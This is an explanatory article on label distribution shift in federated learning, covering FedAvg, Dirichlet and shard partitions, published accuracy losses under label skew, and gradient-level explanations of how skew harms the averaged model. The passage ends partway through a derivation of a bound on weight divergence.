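# Label distribution shift in federated learning: how it harms the global model and why it is hard to tell from ordinary heterogeneity

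## What federated training is and what label distribution shift means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or factories. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a server, which merges the results into one global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but much of it is too private to collect.

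Clients seldom hold similar data. If the model's task is to assign labels (flu or no flu, scratched or intact), clients can differ in how common each label is. Label distribution shift covers any difference of this kind, whether between clients, between one month and the next at the same client, or between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. These differences can make the global model less accurate, and because the data never leave the clients, nobody can compare the datasets directly to see what changed.

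### One round of FedAvg

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It repeats a round of four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (the weights, w).
2. Each chosen client k trains this model on its own nₖ examples. It works through them in small batches, moves the weights a little after each batch in the direction that lowers its error, and may go over the whole set several times.
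3. The client sends its new weights wₖ to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the global model for the next round:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here n is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold. If two clinics take part, one with 300 patients and one with 100, their models get weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the average.

The repeated local passes reduce how often phones must upload over slow connections. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would upload at a megabyte per second or less and take part only while charging and on wi-fi. Computation on such a phone takes very little time compared with communication, so it makes sense to do more of it between uploads.

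The server gets a set of weights and a count of examples from each client. It does not get the patient records, their labels, or the number of patients who had flu. The weights can still reveal something about the data, though. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that for some simple text models, a single update shows exactly which words a user has typed, and later researchers have tried to infer label proportions from updates too. An operator can prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates.

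If all the examples were distributed among the clients at random, each client's error would be an unbiased estimate of the error on the whole collection. Statisticians call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". In heterogeneous, or non-IID, data, the clients' distributions differ, and one client's error may be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall error.

### Label shifts and other shifts

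Write x for the input (a patient's symptoms, a photograph) and y for the label. The joint distribution of the two splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x | y) · P(y)

P(y) gives the label proportions, for example the share of patients who have flu. P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within each label, for example how often flu patients have a fever. A pure label shift changes P(y) but not P(x | y), as when flu is more common at one clinic than another but flu patients at both are equally likely to have a fever.

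| Term | What differs | At the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Label skew | P(y), between clients at one moment | In the same week, 10% of patients at clinic A have flu and 60% at clinic B |
| Temporal label shift | P(y), over time at one client | Flu at clinic A climbs from 10% in October to 60% in January |
| Deployment label shift | P(y), between training and use | City clinics train the model, and a village practice with little flu uses it |
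| Feature shift | The inputs, for a reason other than label proportions | Clinic B buys thermometers that read half a degree too high |
| Concept shift | Which label is correct for the same input | Clinic A diagnoses flu by symptoms, clinic B only after a laboratory test |

A client's label distribution is shifted only relative to a reference distribution, which can come from the client's own past, the other clients, or the setting where the model will be used. For example, if flu has made up 60% of a clinic's labels for years but a much smaller share at neighbouring clinics, the clinic's labels are heavily skewed compared with its neighbours' but have not shifted over time.

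The assumption that P(x | y) stays fixed comes from work on centralised models. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, contrasted label shift, which makes this assumption, with covariate shift, where P(y | x) stays fixed and the inputs change. They argued that label shift suits problems in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, when a person with the symptoms becomes more likely to have the disease but the symptoms that the disease produces do not change. The assumption would fail if a new strain of flu caused less fever, because P(x | y) would then change along with P(y).

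Terminology varies between papers. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey whose list of cases many later papers adopted, uses "concept drift" when inputs with the same label look different across clients. For example, parked cars have snow on them in only some parts of the country. The table lists this as feature shift, and it need not involve any change over time.

### What prevalence does to a diagnosis

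Suppose fever is the only thing the model knows about a patient. Of those with flu, 80% have a fever; of those without, 20% do. Both clinics share these two figures, since flu makes people ill in the same way at either place. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a feverish patient has flu:

P(flu | fever) = P(fever | flu) P(flu) / [P(fever | flu) P(flu) + P(fever | no flu) P(no flu)]

At clinic A, where prevalence is 10%, this comes to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. At clinic B, where prevalence is 60%, it comes to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86. Fever multiplies the odds of flu by four at both clinics, but the odds start at 1 to 9 at clinic A and at 3 to 2 at clinic B.

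So a difference in P(y) alone changes P(y | x), and no single prediction is right for both clinics. If A contributes 300 patients and B contributes 100, flu makes up 22.5% of the pool, and a model that fits the pool perfectly will give every feverish patient a 0.54 chance of flu. That is too high at A and too low at B, and better training will not fix it unless the model is told which clinic each patient comes from.

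Different label proportions also change the distribution of inputs. At clinic A, 26% of patients have a fever, compared with 56% at clinic B. Someone looking only at the temperatures would see a large difference, even though no thermometer is faulty. The definition of feature shift therefore has to exclude changes caused by label proportions.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, a paper on making federated models withstand deliberately altered inputs, proved the general rule that clients with the same P(x | y) but different label proportions must differ in P(y | x). If two clients shared both P(x | y) and P(y | x), Bayes' rule would give P₁(y) / P₁(x) = P₂(y) / P₂(x) for every input x. Inverting both fractions and summing over all inputs gives 1 / P₁(y) = 1 / P₂(y), because P(x) sums to 1, so the label proportions would have to be equal. The proof requires the classes to overlap,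 meaning that any input one class can produce, the others can produce too.

Some papers define label skew the other way round. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), which adjusts a model's raw class scores to the local label mix, starts from a definition in which P(y) varies across clients while P(y | x) stays the same. On its own, this definition describes a possible situation, but P(x | y) has to vary in it. The paper's derivation then treats P(x | y) as stable, and its main experiments distribute images by label from a common pool, which gives every client the same P(x | y). The definition fits the rest of the paper only if the classes are perfectly separable, so that no input could belong to two of them. For example, if every flu patient had a fever and nobody else did, P(flu | fever) would be 1 at any prevalence. The textbook *Dive into Deep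 Learning* (2021) mentions this exception and calls such cases degenerate.

With more than two classes, the exception is slightly wider. Flu and colds may share symptoms as long as their frequencies change by the same factor, while the frequency of broken arms, which share no symptoms with either, can change freely. Real diagnostic data are unlikely to meet this condition. The error in the definition does little harm to the method, whose formulas use the right assumption. But a reader who follows the definition will classify the rise from 0.31 to 0.86 as concept shift, though no patient's correct diagnosis has changed.

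### Where skew and shift come from

According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, most differences between clients arise because each client corresponds to a particular user, place or period.

Label skew between places is the easiest kind to picture. The survey's example is the kangaroo, which lives only in Australia and in zoos. The Flickr-Mammal data, a collection of animal photographs sorted by region, show such skew in real pictures. *ProFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning among neighbouring devices, builds its simulated clients around similar regional skew. In medicine, the skew appears as differences in how common a disease is. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* that countries in the Southern Hemisphere may have more skin cancer because of the ozone hole. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning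 in healthcare, gives differences in baseline prevalence between populations as its standard case of label shift.

Label distributions differ between users because their habits differ. For example, some emoji are popular with one demographic and rarely used by another. Label distributions also change over time, with seasons and outbreaks, and sometimes abruptly. When a factory starts making a new product, the mix of parts its inspection cameras record changes overnight, and may include a kind of defect that is new to every client's data. If the new product also looks different from the old ones, a feature shift occurs at the same time.

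The overall label mix can change even when no client's data change. Phones usually qualify for training at night, when they are idle and charging, so the available clients come from different parts of the world at different hours, and the label proportions change with them. The devices that train a model may also differ persistently from those that use it, because training needs more memory. Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues (2025), in *ATR-Bench*, separate shift between participating clients from shift towards clients that never took part.

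### How researchers simulate label skew

Most experiments split an ordinary public dataset among simulated clients. Li and colleagues explain that privacy rules make real federated data hard to get, and that an artificial split lets researchers set the degree of imbalance exactly. They concede that such a split may miss the structure of real data. The two most common methods are the Dirichlet partition and sharding, which gives each client a small fixed number of classes. In *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, Jimenez G., Solans and colleagues (2024) reviewed 235 papers and found the Dirichlet partition in 27% of them and sharding in 20%.

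Sharding goes back to McMahan and colleagues. They sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits by digit, divided them into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients. Most clients ended up with only two digits, so the other eight were missing classes, meaning labels that belong to the task but don't appear in the client's data. They called this split "pathological" and meant it as a stress test.

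The Dirichlet partition offers a dial instead of a single extreme. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, split a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes among 100 clients. For each client they drew a list of label proportions q at random,

q ~ Dir(α · p)

where p holds the proportions in the whole dataset (here 10% for each class) and α sets how closely clients follow them. They then filled the client with 500 images in those proportions. As α grows, every client comes to resemble the whole; as it shrinks towards zero, each client keeps a single class.

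The same α can mean very different things, because two conventions are in use. Hsu and colleagues spread α over all the classes, so that α = 10 gives each of ten classes a parameter of 1. Other papers, among them *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns a cheap way of fine-tuning large models, give the full α to every class. The average label proportions at a client, with ten equally common classes, work out as follows:

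| Setting | Largest class | Second | Third | Other seven together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, spread over the classes | 94% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| α = 0.1 for each class | 66% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| α = 10, spread over the classes | 29% | 19% | 14% | 37% |
| α = 10 for each class | 15% | 13% | 12% | 60% |

If α = 10 is the parameter for each class, each client's mix of labels is nearly even, but if 10 is the total divided among the classes, a client's most common label is still about thirty times as common as its rarest. A parameter of 1 for each class makes every possible mix equally likely, and most possible mixes are lopsided. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), which tests federated methods on medical images at α = 0.5, wrongly describes that setting of 1 as "uniform across all classes".

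Another variant reverses the draw and divides each class among the clients. Chen and colleagues did this with five clients and a parameter of 0.1. Clients then differ in how much data they hold as well as in label mix, and because FedAvg weights clients by size, the two effects are hard to separate. Notation also varies between papers. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* uses α for the number of shards per client and β for the Dirichlet parameter.

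Both recipes draw every client's examples of a class from one pool, so they produce label skew with P(x | y) held fixed. This skew is cleaner than a real clinic would supply. Both recipes also set the label proportions only once, so nothing shifts over time unless the experimenter redraws them during training. Few experimenters do this. Jimenez G. and colleagues found that label skew is the most studied kind of heterogeneity and that changes over time are among the neglected kinds.

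### Client drift and data drift

"Data drift" and "client drift" are often confused. Data drift is a change in the data over time, as when flu spreads in January. Client drift occurs during local training, when heterogeneous data pull each client's model toward the weights that suit its own data best. The average of these local models can be far from the weights that would suit all clients. *SCAFFOLD* (2019) uses the term in this sense and proposes a correction for the problem.

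Client drift can happen even when the data never change. If flu stays at 10% at clinic A and 60% at clinic B, their local models will diverge in every round. This requires more than one local training step per round, because if all clients took part and each took a single step on its full data, the weighted average would equal one step on the pooled data. Data drift can occur without making the clients' models diverge. If flu rose from 10% to 60% at every clinic in the same week, the data would change greatly, but the clinics' models would still agree with one another.

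## How much accuracy label skew costs: measurements since 2017

The first evidence suggested that label skew slows FedAvg down but does little harm to the final model. McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they split so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. FedAvg still reached 99% accuracy, but when each client made five passes over its data per round, in batches of ten images, this took 229 rounds, compared with 20 for an even split. In the 2017 version of the paper, McMahan and colleagues found it impressive that averaging helped at all when the local models had trained on "entirely different pairs of digits", and they took this as strong evidence that the method is robust.

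The evidence was narrower than the conclusion. MNIST is an easy task, and the test measured only how many rounds the model took to first reach 99% accuracy, even if it got worse afterwards. In one setting, skew eliminated the benefit of extra local training. Clients that took five steps per round, each on their full data, needed 1,000 rounds, while clients that took a single step needed 483. McMahan and colleagues also tested a harder image task, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, but only with an even split.

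In one of their experiments, training took fewer rounds when the data was split unevenly. A model that learned to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, needed 41 rounds with this natural split and 192 with an even one. They guessed that this was because some roles have many lines, which makes local training more useful. Roles differ in much more than their label proportions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of label skew alone.

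### One class per client

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, ran the harder test. They divided MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of one-second recordings of ten spoken keywords equally among ten clients. In one version every client had all ten classes in equal numbers, in another it had two classes, and in the most extreme it had one. For comparison they trained the same networks on the pooled data. With batches of ten, the test accuracies were:

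| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 99.0% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| FedAvg, even split | 99.1% | 82.6% | 86.6% |
| FedAvg, two classes per client | 97.2% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| FedAvg, one class per client | 87.7% | 32.8% | 31.8% |

With an even split, FedAvg came within two points of pooled training on all three tasks, so nearly all of the loss in the last two rows comes from the skew. With one class per client, the loss was 11 points on MNIST, 51 on CIFAR-10 and 55 on the keywords. Later papers usually quote these figures, which are the worst in the study. With larger batches, the losses from the same one-class split were 7, 38 and 44 points.

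It is unclear why small batches did more damage. A client with smaller batches takes more steps between averages, which allows more client drift. But when Zhao and colleagues kept the large batches and had clients make five passes per round instead of one, CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly changed (43.9% and 44.4%), so the number of local steps can't be the whole explanation.

The test data contain all ten classes, as in most of the studies below, so the reference distribution is the pooled label mix. A model that scores poorly on this test could still work well for a client whose future data will all belong to one class.

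### How accuracy falls as skew grows

To find out what happens between the extremes, Zhao and colleagues needed a measure of skew. They took the difference between a client's share of each class and that class's share of the whole population, and added up the absolute values:

dₖ = Σᵢ | Pₖ(y = i) − P(y = i) |

If ten classes are equally common overall and a client has only one of them, that class contributes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the distance and the other nine contribute 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8. A client with two classes in equal parts has a distance of 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.6. In the flu example, where the pooled prevalence is 22.5%, the distance is 0.25 for clinic A and 0.75 for clinic B.

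Zhao and colleagues call this the earth mover's distance. Half of it is the share of a client's examples that would have to change class for its class proportions to match the population's. They built splits at eight distances, with all ten clients at the same distance in each split, and trained for 500 rounds with the larger batches.

| Distance | Share that would have to change class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Keywords |
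|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98.6% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.36 | 18% | 98.6% | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| 0.72 | 36% | 98.5% | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| 1.08 | 54% | 98.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.44 | 72% | 98.0% | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| 1.62 | 81% | 97.6% | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 88% | 96.2% | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 92.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely falls at first as the distance grows. At 1.08, the global model has lost less than three points, even though more than half of a client's examples would have to change class to match the balanced distribution. Most of the loss comes near the maximum distance. With ten balanced classes, a client at 1.764 must have 98.2% of its data in a single class, which leaves 90 of its 5,000 images for all the others. Even so, the model is ten points more accurate than with one class per client. At 1.62, where 450 images come from other classes, it is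 25 points more accurate than with one class per client.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that accuracy depends on the distance and hardly at all on the mix of labels, because five different mixes at the same distance gave almost the same result. This seems slightly too strong. Their two-class clients, at a distance of 1.6, produced a CIFAR-10 model with 67.0% accuracy, lower than the 69.1% at 1.62 with the same batch size. If only the distance mattered, accuracy should have been a little higher at 1.6. A client at 1.62 can still have a few examples of many classes, whereas a two-class client has no examples of eight classes, which may reduce accuracy further. Still, the distance is a good rough guide, and they also proved that it limits how much FedAvg's weights can differ from those of pooled training.

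The steep end of the curve suggested that giving every client some balanced data would help. When Zhao and colleagues sent one-class clients a shared set equal to 10% of all client data, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 44% to 74%. If the server first trained a starting model on this set, each client needed only half of it, or 5% of the total. That is still a lot for one client among ten, since each had 4,000 images of its own and received 2,000 more, which reduced its distance from 1.8 to 1.2. The remedy also requires labelled data that can be shared freely, and the lack of such data is often the reason for using federated learning.

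### Batch normalization

Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*, examined whether the problem was specific to FedAvg or to one kind of network. They tested FedAvg and two other algorithms that reduce communication on four image networks, dividing CIFAR-10 among five clients so that each had two classes no other client had. Compared with an even split, accuracy fell by 3 to 74 points across the three algorithms, and in some runs training broke down completely. They trained until accuracy stopped improving, so more rounds would not have helped.

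The same study found similar losses on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, where one network lost between 8 and 62 points of accuracy. In a face recognition task with two clients, FedAvg was 50% accurate at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, no better than chance.

The most informative run, meant as a control, had clients share their updates after every step, which leaves no room for client drift. This was enough to preserve accuracy in most networks, but ResNet20 still lost 39 points. Hsieh and colleagues traced the loss to batch normalization, a component of many image networks.

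A batch normalization layer rescales its inputs to have an average of zero and a standard spread. During training it computes the average and spread from the current batch of images, and it stores estimates of both for use after training. This works as long as every batch looks roughly like the whole dataset. If one client's batches contain only cats and dogs and another's only ships and lorries, the two clients rescale by different amounts, and the stored estimates may suit neither. Hsieh and colleagues found that batch averages in the first layer of a small network differed between two clients by 6% to 51% under full skew, and by 1% to 5% with an even split.

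Group normalization avoids the problem because it computes the average and spread within each image, over small groups of channels, so the other images in the batch have no influence. In the small network, the change had a large effect:

| Training, two classes per client | Batch normalization | Group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Updates shared after every step | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| FedAvg, 20 local steps per round | 50.2% | 70.0% |

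With an even split and updates after every step, the two versions reached 79.5% and 78.9%. Group normalization therefore removed the entire loss when clients communicated after every step, and about 20 of the 29 points with FedAvg. The remaining nine points are lost because FedAvg lets clients train on their own between averages.

Qu, Balachandar and Rubin (2021), in *An Experimental Study of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Methods*, found the same problem in medical images. They divided brain scans from an Alzheimer's study among four simulated hospitals whose labels hardly overlapped. Accuracy under FedAvg fell by 23% relative to an even split. It fell by 26% when the hospitals shared updates after every step, so infrequent averaging can't have been the main cause. Giving rare classes more weight during training, a standard remedy for imbalance, made FedAvg slightly worse.

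Qu and colleagues then noticed that after each round the hospitals' models were identical except in the batch normalization layers, because the server had averaged the weights but not the stored estimates. When the server averaged the estimates too, accuracy with the weighted training rose by 16%. This is a smaller change than replacing the layers, and it shows that part of a reported accuracy loss from skew can come from a software detail.

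### Partial skew and real geography

Few real clients have classes entirely to themselves. Hsieh and colleagues also tried milder versions, in which they sorted only part of the CIFAR-10 data by label and distributed the rest at random. Since full separation into pairs of classes has a distance of 1.6, sorting 40% of the data gives about 0.64. With group normalization, FedAvg lost:

| Share of data sorted by label | Approximate distance | Loss |
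|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.5 points |
| 40% | 0.64 | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 0.96 | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 1.28 | 5.1 points |
| 100% | 1.6 | 8.9 points |

These losses are close to those Zhao and colleagues found at similar distances with a different network. Accuracy does not fall sharply here, but in their data the sharp fall begins only at distances above 1.6.

To test real skew, Hsieh and colleagues built Flickr-Mammal, a set of 736,005 photographs of 42 kinds of mammal, and treated each continent as a client. After they adjusted for the number of photographs from each continent, Oceania accounted for 92% of the kangaroos and Africa for 72% of the zebras. Compared with a random split of the same photographs, the split by continent lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for FedAvg and 3.7 points for Gaia, one of the two other algorithms tested.

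A loss of three points is worth avoiding, but it is far from the collapse in Hsieh and colleagues' artificial splits. They read it as proof that skew is a major problem in real settings, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. Even zebras, as local as they are, appeared in other continents' data often enough for those clients to learn something about them. Hsieh and colleagues expected larger losses if clients communicated less often. The loss could well be greater with many small clients too, because a single phone or camera records a much narrower range of animals than a whole continent does.

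### Does a pre-trained model solve the problem?

All the experiments described so far, except the shared-data remedy, started from random weights. In practice, a server can often start from a network already trained on a related task with public data. The published results seem to conflict mainly over whether this makes skew harmless.

Zhao and colleagues reported that pre-trained networks learned nothing from FedAvg with one class per client, and that on CIFAR-10 the pre-trained network got worse. In *Where to Begin?*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found instead that pre-training helped. They compared random and pre-trained starts on two image tasks and two text tasks. Pre-trained starts made the gap between even and uneven splits much smaller and let clients make more local passes per round without hurting the final accuracy. The paper also cites two independent studies from the same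 year, one on images and one on multilingual text, that found a benefit.

The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Not described in detail | ImageNet, for the image tasks |
| CIFAR-10 split | One class per client | Dirichlet partition, α = 0.1 |
| Network | Small, no normalization layers | Larger, with group normalization |
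| Server | Plain averaging | Adam, which adapts the size of each update |
| Comparison | Accuracy before and after federated training | Even split against skewed split |

The drop in accuracy depends a good deal on how the data is split. A Dirichlet partition with α = 0.1 gives the average client a distance of about 1.4 or 1.7, depending on which of the two conventions for α applies. Both are severe, but on Zhao and colleagues' curve, most of the drop occurs between 1.62 and 1.8. Pretraining on ImageNet also prepares a model unusually well for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles.

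The last row of the table matters even more, because the two groups asked different questions. A pre-trained network can lose accuracy during federated training and still end up far better than one that started from random weights, as happened in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. With one class per client, their pre-trained network finished at 61.7% on CIFAR-10, against 43.9% from a random start, and at 63.6% on the keywords, against 40.8%. Pre-training roughly halved the accuracy loss relative to pooled training on both tasks. Nguyen and colleagues cite the earlier paper as evidence that pre-training does not help, but its figures show that it does. The two papers differ on how much of the loss remains, and neither group tested an ImageNet network with one class per client, which would settle the question.

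Nguyen and colleagues also looked into why pre-training helps. A lower starting error does not always explain it, because one of their networks began with a larger error on CIFAR-10 when pre-trained than when randomly initialized. Two other differences were more consistent. Clients' updates pointed in more similar directions from a pre-trained start than from a random one, where they were nearly at right angles to each other. The error also changed less abruptly around the pre-trained weights, so a client that moved away from the shared model did less damage. On CIFAR-10, the steepest curvature was 662 around the pre-trained weights and 4,843 around the random ones.

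The benefit depends on having suitable public data. Nguyen and colleagues concede that such data may not exist or may not reflect the people who will use the model.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found both very small and very large accuracy losses. The broadest, *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), simulated 30 clients on image and tabular data. It measured skew with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two clients have identical label mixes and 1 when they share no class. Performance dropped noticeably at particular thresholds, and heterogeneity did heavy damage mainly when it was extreme. The 2018 curve has a similar shape.

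In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) split CIFAR-10 and MNIST in the same ways among 100 clients, with 200 images per client and ten clients taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and speed got steadily worse as more clients held only two classes. On MNIST, the same splits made little difference until every client had a single class. The optimism of 2017 rested largely on MNIST, and Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, that results on that dataset can look better than they would on harder images.

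Tsai and colleagues also tested whether to leave skewed clients out. In their test, 90% of clients had balanced data and the rest had only two, four or seven classes. The global model was more accurate when the skewed clients took part, although it needed more rounds of training.

The study that found the least harm is Umashankar, Tomotaki-Dawoud and Schneider (2026), *The Impact of Federated Learning on Distributed Remote Sensing Archives*, which was completed in 2021. They split 2,100 aerial photographs among four or eight clients and gave each client a disproportionate share of one label. Raising the skew from zero to 40% made no visible difference, and even 80% lowered the scores only slightly. They concluded that skew does not affect FedAvg on this dataset.

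The way Umashankar and colleagues split the data explains much of this. Their harsher settings used labels that each appear in only about 5% of the photographs, so most of the data stayed evenly spread even at 80%. Dividing the photographs among 10, 25 and then 50 clients did far more harm, even though it made the label mixes more alike. Each client probably had too few photographs to learn from. The researchers expect that a larger dataset could give a different result.

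*Benchmarking Federated Learning & Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (Aiersilan, 2026) is at the other end of the range. A point cloud is a set of points in space that traces the surface of an object. Aiersilan sorted a collection of everyday shapes in 40 categories by label and split it into five equal slices, one per client. FedAvg reached 58.5% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for pooled training. The best of thirteen federated methods reached 76.3%. On a second dataset, with head shapes of children whose skull bones fuse too early, pooled training reached 100% and FedAvg 69.6%.

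The methods ranked differently on the two datasets. FedNova, which was best on the everyday shapes, scored only 50.8% on the heads. The test set had 80 heads and repeated runs differed widely, so some of that may be chance. Four methods that change how the server applies the averaged update were close to random guessing on both datasets, including FedAdam, which Nguyen, Wang and colleagues had recommended for pre-trained networks.

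Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *FedCC*, report the most complete failure of existing methods. They gave each of ten clients a single class of CIFAR-10, as Zhao and colleagues had done, and none of the fifteen existing methods they tried exceeded 12.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Their own method reached 67.3%. In FedCC, clients send predictions for a common set of unlabelled images instead of weights, and can label an image "unknown" if it resembles nothing in their training data. At the end, the server keeps all ten client models and combines their predictions, so the 67.3% is not the accuracy of a single averaged model.

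### What separates small losses from collapse

The larger accuracy losses can be compared using the distance between label mixes. Aiersilan measures the loss relative to pooled training, and the other studies measure it relative to an even split.

| Study | Data and split | Distance | Rounds | Reference | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, one class each | 1.8 | 500 | 81.0% | 44.0% |
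| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10, one class each | 1.8 | 15 | – | at most 12.7% |
| Hsieh and colleagues, group normalization | CIFAR-10, two classes each | 1.6 | until accuracy levelled off | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| Hsieh and colleagues, batch normalization | CIFAR-10, two classes each | 1.6 | until accuracy levelled off | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| Aiersilan | Everyday shapes, sorted slices | about 1.6 | 20 | 92.3% | 58.5% |
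| Aiersilan | Head shapes, sorted slices | 1.2 on average | 20 | 100% | 69.6% |

The degree of skew matters most within a single set-up, where accuracy falls slowly and then suddenly as skew increases. It is a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall in a different set-up. FedAvg lost 30 points on the head shapes, even though they have the smallest distance in the table, while the same distance on the CIFAR-10 curve corresponds to a loss of about four points.

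A task that is easy for a model trained on all the data can still be hard for FedAvg. MNIST and the head shapes are both almost trivial when the data is pooled, but FedAvg did well on MNIST and badly on the head shapes. The head-shape dataset had only 320 training examples, or 64 per client, while MNIST has 60,000.

Batch normalization probably contributes to the recent collapses too. Aiersilan's network contains it, and so does the standard form of ResNet20, which Ye and colleagues used for the methods that average weights. But when Aiersilan tested a variant in which clients keep their own normalization layers, it did slightly worse than FedAvg on both datasets. Neither Aiersilan nor Ye and colleagues report a run with group normalization, the change that helped most in 2020.

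The number of rounds may explain even more. Ye and colleagues had clients make 300 passes over their data, 20 in each of 15 rounds. Clients in the 2018 experiment made 500 passes, one per round. The amount of local training was of the same order, but the server merged the models 15 times in the first case and 500 times in the second. Aiersilan stopped after 20 rounds and had no even split for comparison, so some of the 34 points that FedAvg lost on the everyday shapes may be due to short training rather than skew. Hsieh and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiments by training until accuracy levelled off. The 2026 figures show what a skewed federation achieves with few rounds of communication, a realistic limit for phones, but they can't show that FedAvg would have stayed at that level with more.

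## How skewed labels damage the averaged model: explanations since 2018

A client whose data belong mostly to one class trains a model that favours that class. In some settings these errors nearly cancel when the server averages the clients' models, and label skew then does little harm. Most explanations describe when the errors fail to cancel. The effect is easiest to follow in the last layer of the network, where the labels affect the weights most directly.

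### One local step

The last layer gives each class c a score z_c. Part of the score is a constant, the output bias b_c, which makes the class more or less likely for every input alike. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual training error, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct label. Inserting the softmax gives

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

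If b_c rises slightly, z_c rises by the same amount. The last term then grows at the rate p_c. The term −z_y falls at the rate 1 if c is the correct label and does not change otherwise. Averaging over the client's examples gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with the bias:

gradient for b_c = mean predicted probability of c − share of c in the client's data

Training moves each class's bias against its gradient, so the bias falls for classes the model predicts too often for this client and rises for those it predicts too rarely.

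Take a clinic where 80% of patients have a cold, 20% have flu and none have measles, and a new model that gives each disease a probability of one third:

| | Cold | Flu | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Share of the clinic's data | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gradient | −0.467 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| Change in bias at step size 1 | +0.467 | −0.133 | −0.333 |

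Flu goes down as well, although the clinic has flu patients. The difference between a rare class and a missing one appears over the next few steps. If only the biases change, the predicted probabilities develop like this:

| Local steps | Cold | Flu | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 23.0% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 77.5% | 17.3% | 5.2% |

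The flu bias rises again once flu's predicted probability is below 20%, so the prediction eventually settles at flu's true share. The measles bias falls at every step, because its gradient is the predicted probability of measles, which is always above zero. The other weights behind the measles score change in the same way. Training on each of the clinic's patients lowers the measles score for people with similar symptoms, and since measles also causes fever, the score falls for measles patients too.

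Skewed labels do no harm if every client takes part and takes a single step on its full data. The updates from clinics with measles patients then offset those from clinics without, as in pooled training. From the second local step on, each clinic computes its gradient from weights it has already changed, so the updates may no longer offset each other.

### A limit on how far the weights diverge

Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between FedAvg's weights and the weights that pooled training would have reached from the same start. If clients take H local steps of size η per round, then

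gap after this round ≤ Σₖ (nₖ/n) · aₖᴴ · (gap after the last round) + η Σₖ (nₖ/n) · dₖ · Σⱼ aₖʲ · gⱼ

where j runs from 1 to H − 1. The part before the plus sign is the old gap, which local training can widen. The part after it is the new gap that label skew can add during the round. The symbols mean the following:

- dₖ is the distance between client k's label mix and the population's, as defined in the previous section. If all clients have the population's mix, no new gap appears.
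- gⱼ is the largest gradient that any one class produces at a given point on the path of pooled training.
- aₖ = 1 + η Σᵢ Pₖ(y = i) λᵢ, where λᵢ limits how fast the gradient of class i can change as the weights move. Since aₖ is at least 1, a gap can grow with every local step.

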